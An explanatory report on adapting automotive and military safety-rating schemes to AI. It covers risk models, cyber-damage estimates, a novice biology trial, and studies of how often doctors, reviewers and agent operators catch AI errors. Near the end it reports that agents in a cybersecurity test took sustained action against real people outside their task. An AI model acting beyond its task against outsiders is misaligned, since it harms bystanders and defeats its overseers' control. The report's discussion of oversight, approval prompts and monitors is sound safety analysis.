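Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) include severe harm to human rights, greater inequality and unwelcome changes to social norms. They worry that developers who focus on weapons and cyberattacks will neglect harms that build up gradually, such as discrimination by systems that many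 institutions use.

A regulator can often count the people affected by rights violations, even without a tenfold scale for how serious the violations are. If a benefits system wrongly refuses 0.5% of two million applicants, it harms 10,000 people. The regulator could put that number on a tenfold scale and rank the seriousness of the refusal separately, using a few classes defined in words.

The total can still fail to show who bears the harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference from robotaxis, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The interference had not definitively injured anyone, so an injury scale would have missed both the delays and their concentration in one area.

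A scheme could rate each kind of harm on its own scale and base the duties on the highest result, much as a car's safety goal takes the highest ASIL among the events it covers. Officials would not have to combine harms as different as lost benefits and broken bones into one score. They would still have to decide which loss of rights deserves the same precautions as a risk of death, a decision that belongs with a legislature more than with engineers.

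### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the likelihood of rare accidents by breaking them into smaller events. Jackson and colleagues trace its first large-scale use to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. Engineers work out which combinations of failures could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each failure and combine the results. They can estimate how often a reactor will melt down without having seen many meltdowns, because they have data on how often pumps and valves fail.

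*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this does not transfer directly. A neural network can't easily be divided into parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways that nobody included in the diagram, for example by meeting its objective in a way its designers did not anticipate. The paper compares the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

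Their version starts with a system's capabilities, knowledge and access. Assessors trace how each could lead to harm, and also work backwards from possible harms to the features that would allow them. They then put likelihood and severity into broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. The bands resemble automotive classes and suit the quality of the evidence. But assessors without failure data must still choose a band by judgement, and if the bands are powers of ten, being off by one band means a tenfold error.

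### SaferAI's cyber risk models

Murray and colleagues, many of them at SaferAI, tried to produce actual figures for nine kinds of cyberattack. In each case, they estimated yearly damage from four quantities:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected annual damage is $10 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attempts per group to 12, the success rate to 7% and the damage per success to $250,000, the total more than triples to $31.5 million, although none of the four quantities rises by more than half.

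The researchers estimated each quantity without AI from threat reports, past cases and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they used tasks from two tests of hacking ability. They asked experts to assume that an AI could solve a given task, and then to estimate each quantity for attackers with that AI.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited did this for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each of ten quantities across five tasks, which made 50 sets of estimates per expert. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long, so for the others the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

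In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The decreases in the other two are hard to interpret. The language model's output suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages.

The uncertainty was large. Human experts and the language model gave similar probabilities, within 6% on average, but they disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers. The human estimate of the total increase in damage was in some cases more than ten times the model's. Extreme possibilities also skewed the human estimate so much that its average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results.

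Multiplying uncertain numbers tends to produce such spreads. If each of four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, their product could typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. If all four are wrong by that much in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81.

The steps of an attack also depend on one another. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent. If all five depend on the same skill, it could succeed up to 50% of the time. Jackson and colleagues say most current risk models assume independence, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has succeeded.

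They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes quantitative risk modelling for AI as "still in its infancy".

### A laboratory trial with novices

An experiment can replace some of this guesswork. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading language models with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

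The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this could also have been chance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

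The researchers then combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it is consistent with anything from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of finishing.

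Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Their prediction was nearly twice the actual result for the internet group and about five times the actual result for the AI group. A risk model that took its success rates only from expert opinion could be wrong by as much, although one trial can't show that experts usually overestimate how much AI helps.

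Success in the laboratory is only one factor in an attack. The trial supplied the equipment and materials, divided the work into tasks, and did not address how many people would attempt an attack. The results also come from the models and users of mid-2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. A figure like this one needs replacing with almost every generation of models, whereas engineers can use driving statistics for years.

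### Are rough numbers better than none?

Developers and regulators have to decide whether to release or restrict models even if nobody calculates the risk. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, as structured ratings do. The Oxford memo on risk tiers also favors numbers where the data allow.

Rough estimates can also be good enough for comparing options. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models may give very different totals for yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard as the most helpful. If the rankings differ too, researchers can look for the assumption that causes the difference.

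The case against numbers is strongest when someone uses them to declare an AI model safe. Most risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals may be too low. Suppose a regulator will accept at most a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. If the scenarios in the analysis already add up to one in 500, and the estimates are sound, the AI model is over the limit. If they add up to one in 2,000, the missing scenarios could still push the total over the limit. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest cautious, upper-end estimates for enforcing limits, and accept rougher ones for choosing safeguards.

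Experience will not quickly correct a bad estimate. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 99% if catastrophes happen on average once in 1,000 years, and still about 90% if they happen once a century. Ten quiet years would therefore do little to show which estimate was right, although one is ten times the other. Smaller events, such as ordinary cyberattacks, offer a better check, but Jackson and colleagues report that records of them often conflict on the damage and seldom show whether AI played a part.

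## Can people step in when a general-purpose model goes wrong?

The remaining automotive factor, controllability, is a rating of how likely people are to avert harm once something has gone wrong. For a general-purpose model, this depends on who is in a position to act. A user can check the model's advice and an operator can stop an AI agent, but a victim of misuse usually has no contact with the system. In recent experiments, even users and operators missed so many errors that a car engineer would have to assign the worst controllability class.

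### Why engineers can rate a driver

In an ordinary car, engineers know a lot about the person who has to react to a fault. One licensed driver is in the seat and feels the car pull to one side. The driver knows to steer back or brake, and finds out immediately whether it worked. Engineers can therefore cause a fault deliberately and count how many drivers cope.

BMW tested whether drivers would step in when a car that steered itself drifted on highways in Phoenix, Arizona. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes how 20 people drove the car with a safety driver beside them. The safety driver twice made the car drift towards the shoulder, once with an urgent warning and once without. Videos of 18 participants survived, and all 18 took the wheel and steered back, reacting within 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. The safety drivers never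 had to act first, though they sometimes helped to steady the car afterwards.

Even a perfect score from 18 people supports only a modest claim. If a share p of all drivers can cope, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers all do so is:

P(no failures) = pⁿ

If 90% of drivers can cope, the chance that 18 out of 18 succeed in a test is about 15%, so that result doesn't rule out that one driver in ten would fail. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of drivers can cope, the line between C2 and C3, a team needs 29 successes without a failure. To be equally confident of the 99% associated with C1, it needs 299.

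The BMW team also triggered the drifts only when the driver was paying attention. In interviews afterwards, eight of the 18 drivers said the system was responsible for the driving, although the driver was responsible. Seven of those eight had never used such a system before.

The choice of controllability class strongly affects the final level. For a potentially fatal event in an everyday situation (S3, E4), good evidence that nearly all drivers can cope lowers the rating two levels, from ASIL D at C3 to ASIL B at C1.

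### Taking the driver away

The car industry rates automation from level 0 (none) to level 5. At level 2, the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no driver within set conditions, and a level 5 car needs no driver under any conditions.

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) rated five hazards at each level of driving automation from 1 to 5. With an attentive driver at level 1 or 2, four of them were ASIL B, including an unexpected loss of lane centring and too little steering to stay in the lane. All four rose to ASIL D with an inattentive driver at level 2, and at levels 3 to 5. The fifth hazard, too much steering, was ASIL D in every case.

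The team rated level 2 systems twice because of reports that drivers were misusing them. One study it cites found that a distracted driver needs about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning. Others suggest that the driver's attention takes around ten seconds to return to the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and more than 300 metres in ten.

A person with working controls may still be unable to help. In 2018 a self-driving test car with an operator on board killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

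For levels 4 and 5, the lane-centring team chose C3 because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals, and no rule required a backup system that could take over. Schildbach expects the controllability rating to generally rise to C3 from level 3 upwards. The ASIL then depends only on severity and exposure. Nine of the twelve remaining combinations carry an ASIL, compared with half in the full table. The method still works, but designers lose the factor they could influence most.

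Shinde and colleagues propose measuring two other properties of driverless vehicles, transferability and predictability. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a fallback system and reach a safe state in time. Engineers would inject faults and record how quickly the fallback starts, how often it succeeds and where the vehicle ends up. They would also compare the design with what is achievable on a given road, since the shoulder may be blocked when the car should pull over. Predictability is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

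These are useful to measure, but using transferability to lower an ASIL would be circular, because a built-in fallback is one of the item's own safety mechanisms. The same applies to an automated monitor that halts an AI agent. A developer can offer the monitor's success rate as evidence of safety, but that rate doesn't measure whether people could avert the harm.

### The driver's advantages, applied to AI

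| Question | Car driver | User reading advice | Operator supervising an agent | Victim of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can step in? | The driver | The user | The operator, if present | Mostly others, such as the developer, a supplier or the police |
| Do they notice the error? | Yes, the car moves | Only if they know enough to judge the answer | Only if they read the commands or check the results | Often only after the harm |
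| Is there time? | About a second | Usually, since nothing happens until the user acts | Yes, if the agent waits for approval | Rarely |
| Can they undo the act? | Not after a crash | Depends on what they did with the advice | Depends on backups and on whether data has leaked | Sometimes for a payment, not for an infection |
| Can anyone test their success? | Yes | Yes, with planted errors | Yes, with planted commands | Seldom |

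Unlike a moving car, an AI agent can pause before a risky command until someone answers. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that switching off a faulty function leaves the vehicle safe, which is untrue of a driverless car in traffic. Switching off a chatbot is safe. Stopping an agent is often safe too, unless it is halfway through a task such as moving a company's records. AI developers can therefore partly decide how much time people have to step in, but making sure people notice the error is harder.

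### A user reading advice

People often ask a model questions they can't answer themselves, so they are poor judges of its answers. Experts should do better. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats.

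| What the radiologists saw | How often their answer matched a wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 63–80% |

At best, about 75% of doctors avoided the model's error, well short of the 90% required for C2. The model did not necessarily cause all the matching errors, since some doctors might have made the same mistake without AI. Step-by-step reasoning raised overall accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with working alone. But a model can improve doctors' average accuracy and still be hard to control, because controllability concerns only the cases in which the model is wrong.

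Training doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of instruction in using AI. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They diagnosed 76.1% of cases correctly, compared with 90.5% for the group whose suggestions had no deliberate errors. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without deliberate errors, the first group was right in only about 62% of the other three.

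Experience helps people catch a system's mistakes more, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

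Some errors show up only when someone compares many decisions. Each recommendation to reject a woman may look reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who sees one application at a time lacks the feedback that a driver gets from a drifting car. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describe an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

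All of these were experiments, and people may catch more or fewer errors in real work. A doctor with a real patient has more at stake. But real errors are probably rarer than 12 in 40, and people tend to look less carefully for rare errors.

### An operator supervising an agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands on a computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user to approve each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

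The company therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through the work, the software showed each tester a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures while replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers' own files were also not at risk, and people might well be more careful with their own work. But they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to reach C2.

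Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of those rejections probably concern preferences rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people think more carefully about a few substantial decisions than about a long series of small ones.

Many users also stop approving commands one by one. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. In an earlier study by the company, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News puts the share at over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. These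 rates don't measure how many dangerous actions users stopped, and a controllability class requires that number.

There is little evidence about everyday supervision of AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use these agents, finds that most earlier research is either conceptual or tests people on artificial checking tasks. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

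Making actions reversible may offer more protection than having people watch for mistakes. Anthropic graded harm in Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because the user can restore it, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. If a system keeps deleted files for 30 days, the operator has 30 days to notice a mistake instead of a second. A leak can't be undone this way, so approval requests are best saved for actions that can't be reversed.

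### A victim who never meets the system

The automotive definition of controllability includes the reactions of people outside the car. A pedestrian may see a swerving vehicle and jump aside. Someone who receives a fraudulent message written with AI may also be able to avoid harm, for instance by phoning the supposed sender. But a person infected with an engineered virus has no comparable way to react, and may never learn that a model was involved.

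A laboratory supplier might still refuse an order, or the police might find the attacker in time. The definition allows for such external help, but an attacker will try to hide from these people, and nobody can run a realistic trial to count how often they would stop one. The developer's own filters don't count, because they are part of the system. An analyst would have little choice but to assign C3, as with a driverless car.

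A model can harm outsiders even without an attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in a cybersecurity test took sustained action against real people outside their task.

### Oversight without a success rate

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

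- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system in a safe state

These correspond fairly well to the conditions that help a driver, but Article 14 sets no success rate. An automotive analyst has to decide whether about 99% of people would avert the harm, at least 90%, or fewer. Suppose two recruitment tools have the same warnings, training material and stop button, but reviewers catch 95% of one tool's errors and 15% of the other's. An authority could argue that reviewers don't oversee the second tool "effectively", but it would have no figure in Article 14 to cite.

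For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work. As with layered safeguards, the second reviewer adds less if both tend to trust the same confident output.

While the Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine published an argument that the law should require tests of human oversight. Article 14 does not require such tests, but a provider could run one by planting known errors among real outputs. If the errors and reviewers were typical, 29 catches in a row would support a claim that reviewers catch at least 90% of errors, by the same arithmetic as for drivers. Requiring the same catch rate for all uses would make little sense, since missing a cancer is more serious than missing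 a spelling mistake. Requiring providers to measure and publish their catch rates would avoid that problem.

Article 14 also leaves out much of what agents do. Writing software is not a listed high-risk use, so a programming agent isn't subject to the article merely because it can run dangerous commands.

### Rating the control given to the software

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates software by how much control it has over a hazard and how severe the resulting accident could be. These two factors give an index from 1 to 5, where software rated 1 needs the most safety work. The rating doesn't require an estimate of how often people would prevent an accident, or a probability of software failure, which analysts can rarely derive from past data.

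| Control given to the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nobody and nothing can step in to prevent the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to act, or an operator must act immediately on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: a person or another system must complete the command, or make the decision, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
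| 4. Influential: the software only supplies safety-related information | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth safety tests at index 1, but need only run safety-specific tests at index 4.

The standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012. DeLuca and Vega (2024), two US defence officials, report in their presentation *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in it, and that an edition F would follow only if the group recommended one and a standards council approved. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the version amended in September 2023 as the most current. Users can adapt the scheme. For example, a US Air Force test centre keeps the five categories but treats risks that the standard calls "serious" as "high".

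The categories fit agents well because they follow from permissions that someone can inspect. Take an agent that maintains a company's database, where a bad change could cost $5 million, a critical loss under the standard. If the agent only suggests changes, it is in category 4 and gets index 4. If an engineer must carry out each change and several independent safeguards back up the engineer, it gets index 3. If the agent makes the changes itself but an independent system has time to stop them, it gets index 2, and without such a system, it gets index 1. The company can assign the index before it has any data on how often the agent fails.

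A company can misrate an agent in two ways. It can count a person who clicks "approve" as a safeguard without checking that the person catches anything. If operators miss 86% of dangerous commands, the agent is in practice much closer to category 1 than to category 3. The company can also rate the agent on its cautious settings when users can quickly switch them off. It should rate the agent on the most control that users can give it, or lock the settings.

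The index also requires code analysis, which reveals little about how a trained model will behave. The scheme also fits misuse poorly. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon only supplies information and controls no equipment, so it would be in category 4 at most. Even if the outcome were catastrophic, its index would be 3, the same as for an autonomous system that could cause only marginal harm. For misuse, the information a model can provide matters more than what its users allow it to control, which is a reason to keep capability thresholds alongside any rating of this kind.
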